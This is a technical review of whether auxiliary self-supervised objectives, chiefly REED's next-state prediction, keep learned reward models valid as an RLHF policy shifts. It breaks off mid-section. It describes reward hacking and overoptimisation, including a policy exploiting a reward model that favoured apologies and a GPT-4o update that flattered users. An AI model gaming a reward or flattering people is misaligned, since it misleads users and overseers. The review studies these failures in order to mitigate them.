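# Can self-supervised auxiliary objectives keep learned rewards valid as the policy changes?

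## Learned rewards and the shift an improving policy creates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a number that rates what the system did. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. A program can measure how far a simulated robot has run, but a good backflip or a summary worth reading is much harder to specify. One common solution is to learn the reward from people. They compare examples of behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour in line with their choices, and training adjusts the policy to earn higher scores.

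A reward model learns from the behaviour of one policy and then has to score the behaviour of another. Training on the scores changes what the policy does, so the data to be scored drift away from the data that people labelled, which is called policy-induced shift. One proposed remedy is to give the reward model a second training task, called an auxiliary objective. The task is self-supervised if its targets come from the data rather than from human labels, as when the model predicts the next state of the environment. The hope is that the extra task keeps the model using internal features that still give correct rewards as the policy changes, an idea we call anchoring.

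### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Their policy acted in the simulator and produced trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A person then watched two segments of one to two seconds each, as video clips, and picked the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ scores every single step, and a segment's score is the sum over its steps. To get from two sums to a prediction about the person's choice, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

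$$P(\text{segment 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}},\qquad \hat R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$$

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ for the segment the person chose. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

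The policy and the reward model were trained at the same time. The policy gathered new trajectories and was trained to increase its score under the current reward model. People compared segments from those trajectories, and the reward model was refitted to all comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, so for the rest, the policy's only feedback was the reward model's score.

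With language models the unit of comparison is a whole response to a prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, sampled four continuations of each text and asked labellers for the best. Their reward model was the same language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Pairs are now the more usual format. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the loss for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ as

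$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss, with one score per response instead of a sum over steps. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Only the differences between those scores matter, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

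The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the starting model that usually also produced the labelled responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid. The robot policies of Christiano and colleagues had no reference policy because they learned the task from scratch, and the robotics algorithm limited only the size of each update. The same penalised objective applies to a robot once it has an earlier policy worth staying close to.

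### Why the shift is built in

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each response as a free variable, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$\hat r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

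Apart from the score and the log-ratio, every term is the same for all responses. The log-ratio therefore equals $\hat r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In words, the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and renormalised. This is an exponential tilt. With a large $\beta$ the policy hardly moves, and with a small one it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

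Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, conclude that a small average error on the reference policy's data does not by itself guarantee a good tilted policy. Training also shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, including some that score high because the reward model is wrong. If the model over-scores one response by $\Delta$ relative to another, the error multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this rule to errors that labellers introduce.

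Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good. Under the reference policy, the reward model correctly scores 99% of them at 0 but gives the remaining 1%, a loophole, a score of 5. The mean scoring error is therefore 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. After the policy trains with $\beta=1$, the ordinary responses keep a weight of 0.99, while the loophole's weight becomes 0.01 × $e^5$, or about 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.47 gives the loophole a share of 60%, and the mean scoring error rises to about 3. The reward model's parameters have not changed, but training on its scores has made the responses it scores wrongly much more common.

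A modest change in policy is enough to do this. The KL divergence between the two policies in the example is about 2.1 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled responses by score, a routine procedure in this research, produces a divergence of about 6 nats.

Loopholes of this kind occur in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to produce such responses persistently, and training collapsed.

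### Covariate shift and conditional shift

In statistical terms, the old policy's behaviour is the source, the distribution that has labels, and the new policy's behaviour is the target, the distribution on which the model must work. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Under conditional shift, which Zhao calls concept shift, the correct label for a given input differs between source and target.

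Policy-induced shift resembles covariate shift, because a person's opinion of a given response does not depend on which policy wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues start from the fact that no real reward model agrees with people on every possible response; covariate shift would not harm one that did. A network of limited capacity cannot fit every response exactly, and the best fit for the old policy's responses is generally not the best fit for the new policy's. They show that this remains true with unlimited labels, so training may never reach the best policy. They propose importance weighting, which gives old comparisons more weight when the new policy would be likely to produce the responses in them.

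A reward model computes features from its input, then computes a score from those features. Suppose the features record a response's length and confident tone but not whether its claims are true. If long, confident answers from the old policy were mostly right, a high score for them was correct. If the new policy writes long, confident answers that are mostly wrong, the same features should now get a low score. This is still covariate shift for the raw text, but it is conditional shift for the features, so no function from these features to a score can be accurate for both policies. Anchoring is an attempt to learn features whose relationship to the correct score stays the same when the policy changes.

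### Overoptimisation

A policy is overoptimised when further training raises its score under the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. The loophole example is a mild case because quality stays the same as the mean score rises from 0.05 to 3.

Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy using only a small model's scores, while tracking the gold scores as well. The small model's score kept rising during optimization, but the gold score rose and then fell.

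The gold score followed $d(a-bd)$ when the policy picked the best of $n$ samples and $d(a-b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The first formula peaks at $d=a/2b$. Gao and colleagues fitted it on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given $d$, though they warned that this result could depend on training settings.

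The reason the gold score falls matters for anchoring. In *Lecture 9* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert argues that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation, because the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never the true goal. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, three days after release, fits this account. A reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the primary rewards, and the model flattered its users. Better features would not have fixed this, because the labels themselves rewarded the wrong behaviour.

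In the gold-reward experiments, however, the labels were correct by construction, and the gold score still fell. Independent, normally distributed scoring error does not explain the fall either. Gao and colleagues show that with such error, selecting for a high score would still raise the gold score, though by less than the learned reward predicted. A fall requires either noise with heavier tails or errors that grow where the policy moves. Anchoring could address only the growing errors.

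Adding labels helps, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40%. Their proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others, so a label carries no information about unlabelled responses. Real reward models generalise (the test prompts were absent from training), but the same formula still fitted their results closely. This slow growth is a practical reason to try using unlabelled data.

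### One encoder, two heads

The usual design for anchoring splits the reward model into parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a list of numbers that serves as the model's features. A reward head, often a single linear layer, reads the score from the representation. An auxiliary head reads something else from it, such as a prediction of the next state in dynamics-aware reward models for robots. Training minimises a weighted sum

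$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

in which $\lambda$ is now simply the weight of the auxiliary loss. Both losses adjust the encoder, and the auxiliary head is no longer needed once training ends. Research on adapting models to new domains uses the same layout, as Zhao describes, with a second head that tries to tell source from target.

The auxiliary loss is attractive because it can train on any behaviour, including what the current policy has just produced, whereas the preference loss needs pairs that someone has compared. However, the auxiliary loss contains no human judgement, so it can influence which features are available to the reward head but cannot supply the correct score for them.

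### Three tests of validity

A learned reward is valid if it ranks the current policy's behaviour correctly and optimising it produces behaviour that is good by the true reward. Experimenters can test this in three ways, which may give different results.

Fresh-sample accuracy is the most direct measure of whether a learned reward is still valid. The experimenter samples new behaviour from the current policy, gets true judgements on pairs of samples (from people, a gold reward or a simulator's known reward function) and counts how often the reward model picks the better one. The result applies only to the policy tested, so a reward model that passes may fail after another thousand policy updates.

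Policy return is the true reward collected by a policy trained on the learned reward. It measures what users care about, but it depends on everything else that affects training, such as the algorithm, the penalty and when training stops, as well as on the quality of the learned reward. An auxiliary task can raise policy return without improving the learned reward if the policy shares the reward model's features and learns faster because of them.

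Retraining return is the strictest test. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch and measures that agent's true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in the runs they compared most closely. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the long runs filled the comparison data with good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. In a small grid world, they could examine the cause directly and found that the network gave spuriously high rewards to places the original agent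 seldom visited. The environments were simple, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the grid worlds. Still, the result shows that the original agent can achieve a high return even when the learned reward is useless for training a new agent.

The gap between policy return and retraining return is widest when the reward and policy are trained together, as in the robot experiments. In a language-model pipeline that collects labels once, the reward is already frozen when policy training begins, and training "from scratch" means starting from a reference policy.

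Accuracy on a held-out dataset, which papers on reward models report most often, differs from all three of these measures. It uses pairs that the current policy did not produce, and nobody has optimised anything against the scores. In the loophole example, only about 2% of random pairs from the reference policy compare the loophole with an ordinary response, so the error barely affects measured accuracy. Among pairs from the tilted policy, 48% do. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark, tests whether a reward model can find the one correct response among four, mostly written by a pool of 20 other models. Its scores correlate well with results from picking the best of several samples from a policy. In reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different base models,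 whatever the benchmark score.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case. It compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and have almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, 65.2% and 65.1%). Each reward model was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. On the first benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse had reached 59% of its correct verdicts for a wrong reason, against 40% for the other. Held-out results are still of some use, since Gao and colleagues saw weak signs that reward models with equal held-out loss resist optimisation about equally well, but their models shared one architecture and one source of labels. An auxiliary objective changes how a model arrives at its scores,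 and held-out accuracy can miss that kind of difference.

Proposals for keeping a reward valid fall into four groups. The first would train the reward model to predict the dynamics of its environment. The second, for language models, would keep training the reward model to generate text so that it retains what it learned in pretraining. The third would apply self-supervision to the current policy's outputs, where the shift occurs. Proponents of the fourth doubt that label-free tasks address the problem, and rely on collecting new labels, reweighting old ones and limiting how far the policy can move.

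## The case for predicting environment dynamics

When a person compares two clips of a walking robot, the choice usually depends on what happened, such as whether the robot fell. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argue that a reward model should represent what actions lead to. Their method, REED, trains the reward model's encoder to predict the next state. A follow-up from the same group at Apple, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024), adds tasks with image observations, more competing methods, and two experiments on the learned reward itself. Those two experiments come closest to testing whether the reward stays valid.

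### Judging outcomes instead of actions

The preference loss constrains only a segment's total score, so two actions with the same result can get quite different scores. Suppose a simulated walker is falling forward and will hit the ground whichever knee it bends. If the labelled clips show only the left knee bending, the network may learn a low score for that action and an arbitrary score for the other. Both actions lead to nearly the same next state, so an encoder that predicts the next state well should give them similar features. A score learned for one would then carry over to the other.

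Metcalf and colleagues also expect REED to make the scores more stable from one reward update to the next, because the encoder learns from much more data than the labels cover. With a budget of 50 labels on their walker task, each label compares two segments of 50 steps, so the labels cover at most 5,000 steps. The agent has taken about 200,000 steps by the time labelling ends, and the encoder can learn from all of them. This also links REED to anchoring, since the encoder can train on new behaviour before anyone has labelled it. However, their main aim was to need fewer labels, and they did not test REED as a remedy for overoptimisation.

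### Bayesian REX, a precursor

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had already combined preferences with self-supervised tasks. Their method, Bayesian REX, learned a reward for each of five Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play. They expected that features trained only on so few rankings might overfit and miss what the true reward depends on. They therefore trained a representation of 64 numbers on the rankings and on four other tasks:

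- inverse dynamics: identify the action taken between two successive observations
- forward dynamics: predict the next features from the current features and the action
- temporal distance: estimate how many steps separate two moments in a recording
- autoencoding: reconstruct the screen image from the features

They then froze the representation and fitted a linear reward to it. They sampled 200,000 plausible sets of weights instead of choosing one, which gave them an average score and a measure of uncertainty for any policy.

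Brown and colleagues also trained versions without some of the losses. They optimised policies on two estimates of the reward for each version, and the figures here are for the better of the two. With the four self-supervised tasks alone, the policy averaged 180 points at Beam Rider and 0 at Enduro, so in some games these tasks could not replace the ranking loss. The ranking loss alone gave 4,276 and 479 points, and the combination gave 5,870 and 488. Adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking loss improved the score in three of the five games, but at Space Invaders the combination scored clearly lower than the ranking loss alone (1,119 points against 1,482).

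The finished rewards were also badly wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. In Seaquest, an agent that does nothing scores no points but survives until the emulator times out. The learned reward gave this agent an average of 2,472, against about 56 for the best of four ordinary policies. Adding a single ranked recording of the idle agent corrected the error. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true score, on 2,000 steps from each. The policy trained on the learned reward received 68 from that reward, against 37 for the other, although it scored only 649 points in the game against 2,135. This reward had been trained with all four auxiliary tasks, and it still overrated the policy that had optimised it.

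However, those tasks used only the original 12 recordings, so the encoder never trained on anything the new policies did. REED instead trains the encoder on the policy's own experience.

### How REED trains the encoder

REED is added to an existing preference-learning method, which is PEBBLE in most of the experiments. PEBBLE starts by exploring without any reward, so that the first clips shown to the teacher are varied. After each update of the reward model, it rescores all its stored experience. REED's prediction task comes from self-predictive representations (SPR), a technique that other researchers had developed for policy encoders.

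Each training example is a transition, consisting of a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the state $s_{t+1}$ that followed. One encoder processes the state and another the action, and a third network fuses the two results:

$$z^s_t=f_s(s_t),\qquad z^a_t=f_a(a_t),\qquad z^{sa}_t=f_{sa}(z^s_t,z^a_t)$$

A predictor $g$ then estimates the features of the next state, $\hat z^s_{t+1}=g(z^{sa}_t)$. Metcalf and colleagues made $g$ a single linear layer so that the fused representation $z^{sa}$ has to hold most of the information about the next state. The target is the same state encoder's output for the actual next state, $z^s_{t+1}=f_s(s_{t+1})$. Further linear layers reduce the prediction and the target to short vectors, $\hat y$ and $y$, which the loss compares.

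The cosine version of REED minimises

$$L_{\cos}=-\cos\big(\hat y,\ \mathrm{sg}(y)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. The stop-gradient, sg, means that each training step treats the target as fixed and adjusts the encoder only through the prediction. Without it, training could reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

The contrastive version requires the prediction to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. In slightly simplified form, its loss is

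$$L_{\mathrm{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y_k)/\tau}}$$

where the $y_k$ are the candidates and $\tau$ is 0.005. With such a small $\tau$, an advantage of just 0.01 in cosine multiplies a candidate's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the loss is sensitive to tiny differences between states.

If the representation collapses, so that the encoder gives every state the same features, the cosine is always 1 and the cosine loss reaches its minimum, although the encoder has learned nothing. The contrastive loss stays at $\log n$ in this case, because identical features make all $n$ candidates equally likely.

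The separate state encoder matters when the policy changes because it makes the prediction target for a given transition depend only on the state that the environment produced. Ordinary reward networks take the state and action together, so computing features for the next state would require the next action, which the policy chooses. The target would then depend on the policy, and, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so would the reward function.

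The reward head is a linear layer on $z^{sa}$. Instead of minimising a weighted sum of the preference and prediction losses, REED alternates between them in a repeating cycle:

1. The encoder trains on the prediction task, using every transition collected so far.
2. The program selects the pairs of segments on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and the teacher labels them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
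4. PEBBLE rescores the stored transitions, and the policy trains on them until the next round, 20,000 or 30,000 steps later on the locomotion tasks.

The prediction loss constrains the features less than the argument about outcomes implies. For the walker, $z^{sa}$ has 256 entries, which one linear layer reduces to 20 and another reduces to the 5 that the loss compares. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the loss depends on at most five weighted sums of the 256 features. Two actions with the same outcome need to agree on those sums, but their features can still differ in the other 251 directions. The reward head also uses those directions, so REED encourages similar scores for similar outcomes but does not enforce them.

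### Results with simulated teachers

Metcalf and colleagues used a program instead of human teachers to compare segments by their true reward. In the most accurate setting, the program always chose the segment with the higher total. Five other settings dropped labels, added errors or changed how the program compared segments. The simulated robot tasks came from DeepMind Control, for locomotion, and MetaWorld, for moving objects with a robot arm. They ran every condition ten times.

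Their main measure is a form of policy return. At each point in training, they divide the true reward earned by the policy trained on the learned reward by the true reward of a policy trained directly on the true one, then average these ratios over the whole run. A policy can therefore improve its figure by learning faster as well as by ending up better, and figures above 1 are possible. With accurate labels, the results for locomotion were:

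| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With REED, cosine | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 200 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 200 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
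| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The gains with 50 labels are large. On walker-walk, the cosine version gains 0.45, more than five times the standard error, even though results varied between runs with standard deviations of around 0.2. With 500 labels, its gain falls to 0.12, less than one and a half standard errors. On cheetah-run, most of the advantage is gone by 200 labels. On quadruped-walk, however, REED still leads 1.3 to 0.94 with 2,000 labels.

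Metcalf and colleagues summarise their results as REED matching PEBBLE with a tenth of the labels, 50 instead of 500. That holds on quadruped-walk, where REED with 50 labels outperforms PEBBLE with 500. It is only approximately true on the other two tasks, where REED with 50 labels reaches 0.66 on walker-walk and 0.70 on cheetah-run, while PEBBLE with 500 reaches 0.74 and 0.86.

REED also did better than three other extensions of PEBBLE when labels were scarce. SURF generates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions, RUNE directs exploration towards behaviour whose reward is uncertain, and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) uses the policy's performance when updating the reward. With 50 labels, SURF scored 0.47 on walker-walk and 0.55 on cheetah-run, RUNE scored 0.23 and 0.32, and MRN scored 0.38 on both. On cheetah-run, SURF came fairly close to the cosine version of REED without predicting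 dynamics.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to PrefPPO, which is Christiano and colleagues' original method with PPO as the policy-training algorithm. With 50 labels, REED again improved quadruped-walk, from 0.68 to 0.90 or 1.2 depending on the loss, and raised walker-walk slightly, from 0.51 to 0.58, but it lowered cheetah-run from 0.50 to 0.44 or 0.47. With 200 labels, it lowered walker-walk from 0.93 to 0.78 with the cosine loss and 0.81 with the contrastive loss. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker results to PPO's slow learning, which leaves too little variety in the stored transitions. If so, the value of the auxiliary task depends on how much the policy explores.

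Incorrect labels also limit how much REED helps. Metcalf and colleagues say its benefits are especially pronounced when the teacher makes errors, but their quadruped results do not fit this well. With 500 accurate labels, REED raised the figure by about 0.54. When the teacher got 10% of the labels wrong, the gain was only 0.10 to 0.16. REED still helped, but predicting the next state does not identify which labels are wrong.

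### Controls for architecture and extra training

REED encodes states and actions separately, trains the encoder on far more data, and makes it predict the next state. Metcalf and colleagues ran two controls to find out which of these changes mattered.

The first control used the new architecture without the prediction task. It performed about as well as ordinary PEBBLE on the locomotion tasks, so the architecture does not explain the full method's gain there. With 500 labels on walker-walk, for example, the control scored 0.68 and PEBBLE scored 0.74, while the full method reached 0.86 or 0.90.

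On MetaWorld, the architecture may well account for REED's gains. The comparison included two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, with budgets of 2,500 to 20,000 labels. With accurate labels, the architecture alone matched or beat contrastive REED, which adds the prediction task, in seven of the eight combinations of task and budget. With 2,500 labels on the button task, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the new architecture alone 0.58 and contrastive REED 0.49. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the architecture is not the source of REED's gains, but their results support that only for locomotion.

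The second control replaced next-state prediction with a task that has nothing to do with dynamics. The agent received images, and the encoder learned to match each image with a slightly altered copy of itself. This task trains the encoder on the same stored experience as REED, so it shows how much of the benefit comes from extra training in general. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels, the results with the cosine loss were:

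| Task, from images | PEBBLE | With altered images | With REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Matching altered images produced about a third of REED's gain on walker-walk, three-fifths on quadruped-walk and most of it on cheetah-run, where every method did badly. This is good evidence that predicting dynamics added to the gain on the first two tasks. It also shows that a substantial part of the gain came from training on unlabelled experience of any kind. The control is imperfect because the altered-image task trains only the state encoder, while REED also trains the part of the network that combines states with actions. That extra training could explain some of the remaining difference.

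### Why the cosine version collapsed on MetaWorld

The cosine version of REED failed on the MetaWorld tasks when the agent received numerical state readings. Its representation collapsed so often that Metcalf and colleagues listed the result as "Collapses" instead of giving scores. They suspect that successive states are too similar. A robot arm moves slowly and much of the scene stays still, so an encoder can get a cosine similarity close to 1 by passing the current state through almost unchanged, without learning anything about the action.

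Measurements in the later paper support this explanation. The average cosine similarity between stored observations was 0.9 for state readings and 0.7 for images, and the cosine version did not collapse on images. With 2,500 labels on a drawer-opening task, the cosine version raised PEBBLE's score from 0.39 to 0.55, and the contrastive version raised it to 0.60. For the image versions of MetaWorld, Metcalf and colleagues also had the encoder predict five steps ahead instead of one, which gives the scene time to change.

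The contrastive version avoided collapse, but it had a different shortcut on state readings. These include the goal's position, which changes between episodes, so an encoder can often pick out the right candidate by matching that position, again without learning what the action does. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this explains the small gains on MetaWorld.

Too much training on the prediction task can also make the reward model worse at predicting preferences. Metcalf and colleagues found this on the image version of the sweeping task, where frequent training overfitted the prediction task, so they ran it at only every fifth reward update. They list repetitive experience as a general cause of this overfitting. A nearly finished policy tends to produce repetitive experience, so the auxiliary task may become less useful late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from its early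 behaviour.

### Do the scores stay stable?

Two experiments in the appendix of the 2024 paper are stronger evidence here than policy return because they test the learned reward more directly. Both use the cosine version of REED. In the first, Metcalf and colleagues took stored transitions from walker-walk and quadruped-walk and measured how much each transition's score varied as the reward model was updated. With few labels, the scores varied less under REED than under PEBBLE alone. With about 500 labels or more, the two methods differed little.

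Stable scores make the policy easier to train, because PEBBLE rescores old experience after every update, and large changes would mean training it on rewards that keep changing. But stable scores can still be wrong. A model that gave every transition the same score, for example, would have no variance. The test would also count some harmless changes as variance, such as adding the same constant to every step's score. The result fits the view that REED stabilizes the reward, but it does not show that the scores were right for the current policy.

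### Reusing a frozen reward

The second experiment measures retraining return. Metcalf and colleagues trained new policies on frozen rewards for all three locomotion tasks, with several label budgets and kinds of teacher. New policies generally did better on a REED reward than on an ordinary PEBBLE reward. This is the best evidence that REED improves the reward itself, because the new policy receives only scores from the encoder.

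Comparing the new policy with the original one is a better test of anchoring, because REED could improve the reward in both settings just by having better features from the start. If REED also made the reward more robust to a change of policy, performance should fall less when a new agent uses the reward than it does without REED.

Results differed between the two tasks that Metcalf and colleagues discuss in detail. On walker-walk, new policies did slightly worse than the originals, with or without REED, except when REED was used with 200 labels. Metcalf and colleagues take the drop as a sign that both kinds of reward had overfitted to their training transitions.

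The results on quadruped-walk are more favourable. With 200 labels, new policies trained on the REED reward matched the original policies, and with more labels they did better. Without REED, the new policy did worse, the same or better depending on the number of labels. With more than 200 labels, new agents even learned faster on the REED reward than on the true reward, which surprised Metcalf and colleagues. This is useful in practice, but a learned reward can differ from the true one and still be easier to learn from, so a good return doesn't prove that the learned reward is accurate.

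REED also had an advantage in this test that has little to do with handling unfamiliar behaviour. Its encoder had trained on the original agent's experience, including the clumsy early stages, and the new agent used the same simulator and training algorithm, so much of what the new agent did may have been familiar to the encoder. Metcalf and colleagues also did not vary how long the first agent trained, the condition under which McKinney and colleagues saw retraining fail without an auxiliary task.

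### Better features, more data or anchoring

REED's results have at least three possible explanations. Its features may help the reward model learn more from each label, which would improve the reward for every policy, including the one that supplied the labels. The encoder may benefit from training on extra data regardless of the auxiliary task, as it did when the task used altered images. Or the features may help keep the reward valid as the policy changes. Only the third explanation concerns policy-induced shift, and the experiments do not separate it from the other two.

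One difficulty is that the reward model keeps receiving labels for new behaviour as the policy changes. On the locomotion tasks, the teacher labels clips in ten rounds, drawing each round from the agent's recent and older experience. A method that learns more from each label will therefore look better at coping with the shift. This may also be why the benefit faded on walker-walk and cheetah-run as label budgets grew, since the features have less to add when each round provides more labels.

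Labelling stops before the policy finishes training. On walker-walk, ten rounds at intervals of 20,000 steps take up about 200,000 of the 500,000 steps. On quadruped-walk, labelling takes up about 300,000 of a million. For the rest of the run, the policy changes without new labels, which is the situation anchoring is meant for, but the published averages combine this period with the earlier one. The prediction task also runs only when the reward model is updated, which normally happens alongside labelling. If both stop together, the encoder does not train on the policy's later behaviour, and any protection has to come from features it learned earlier.

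A direct test would be easy to run in these simulators because the true reward is known. An experimenter could stop collecting labels early and keep training the policy, continuing the prediction task on new transitions in one group of runs and switching it off in another. Measuring fresh-sample accuracy at regular intervals would show whether it falls more slowly in the first group. A third group could run the altered-image task on the same transitions, to separate the effect of predicting dynamics from the effect of training on extra data. Metcalf and colleagues measured returns, score variance and reuse, but not fresh-sample accuracy.

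On present evidence, REED is a good way to learn a reward for simulated locomotion from a few dozen to a few hundred labels. The evidence for anchoring is weaker and comes mainly from reward reuse in quadruped-walk.

### Other uses of learned dynamics

Related work has mostly used predicted dynamics for other purposes. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) trained the dynamics and reward models as separate networks. Their agent uses the dynamics model to plan and to simulate clips for people to compare, which saves time and avoids risky trials on a real robot. They also pretrained the reward model on simulated behaviour, ranking trajectories with more random actions below those with fewer. The agent in *UBP2* (2026) also plans with learned dynamics, favouring plans whose reward, dynamics or long-term value is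 uncertain so that it explores more efficiently. Neither paper retests REED's claim about shared features.

*RENEW* (2026) reverses the relationship by using human preferences to train the dynamics model. People judge which imagined trajectories are more physically plausible, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those trajectories. This addresses a problem with planning inside an inaccurate model. If a model of a maze lets the agent pass through walls, someone who judges only progress towards the exit may prefer the impossible route, and a reward trained on that choice reinforces the error. They would reject the route if they were judging plausibility. REED avoids this problem because its encoder and reward head train only on transitions that took place in the environment.

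## The case for preserving text generation in language reward models

REED has to teach a robot's reward model useful features from scratch, but a language reward model starts with them because developers build it from a language model trained on a huge amount of text. Developers usually remove the language-modelling head, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), add a reward head with random weights, and train the network on preferences. This training may damage the original features. The damage may be worst for text unlike the labelled responses, and a changing policy may start to write such text. One proposed remedy is to keep the language-modelling head and continue training it, so that the features must still support text generation.

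### How fine-tuning distorts features

The argument is based on a result about image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head.

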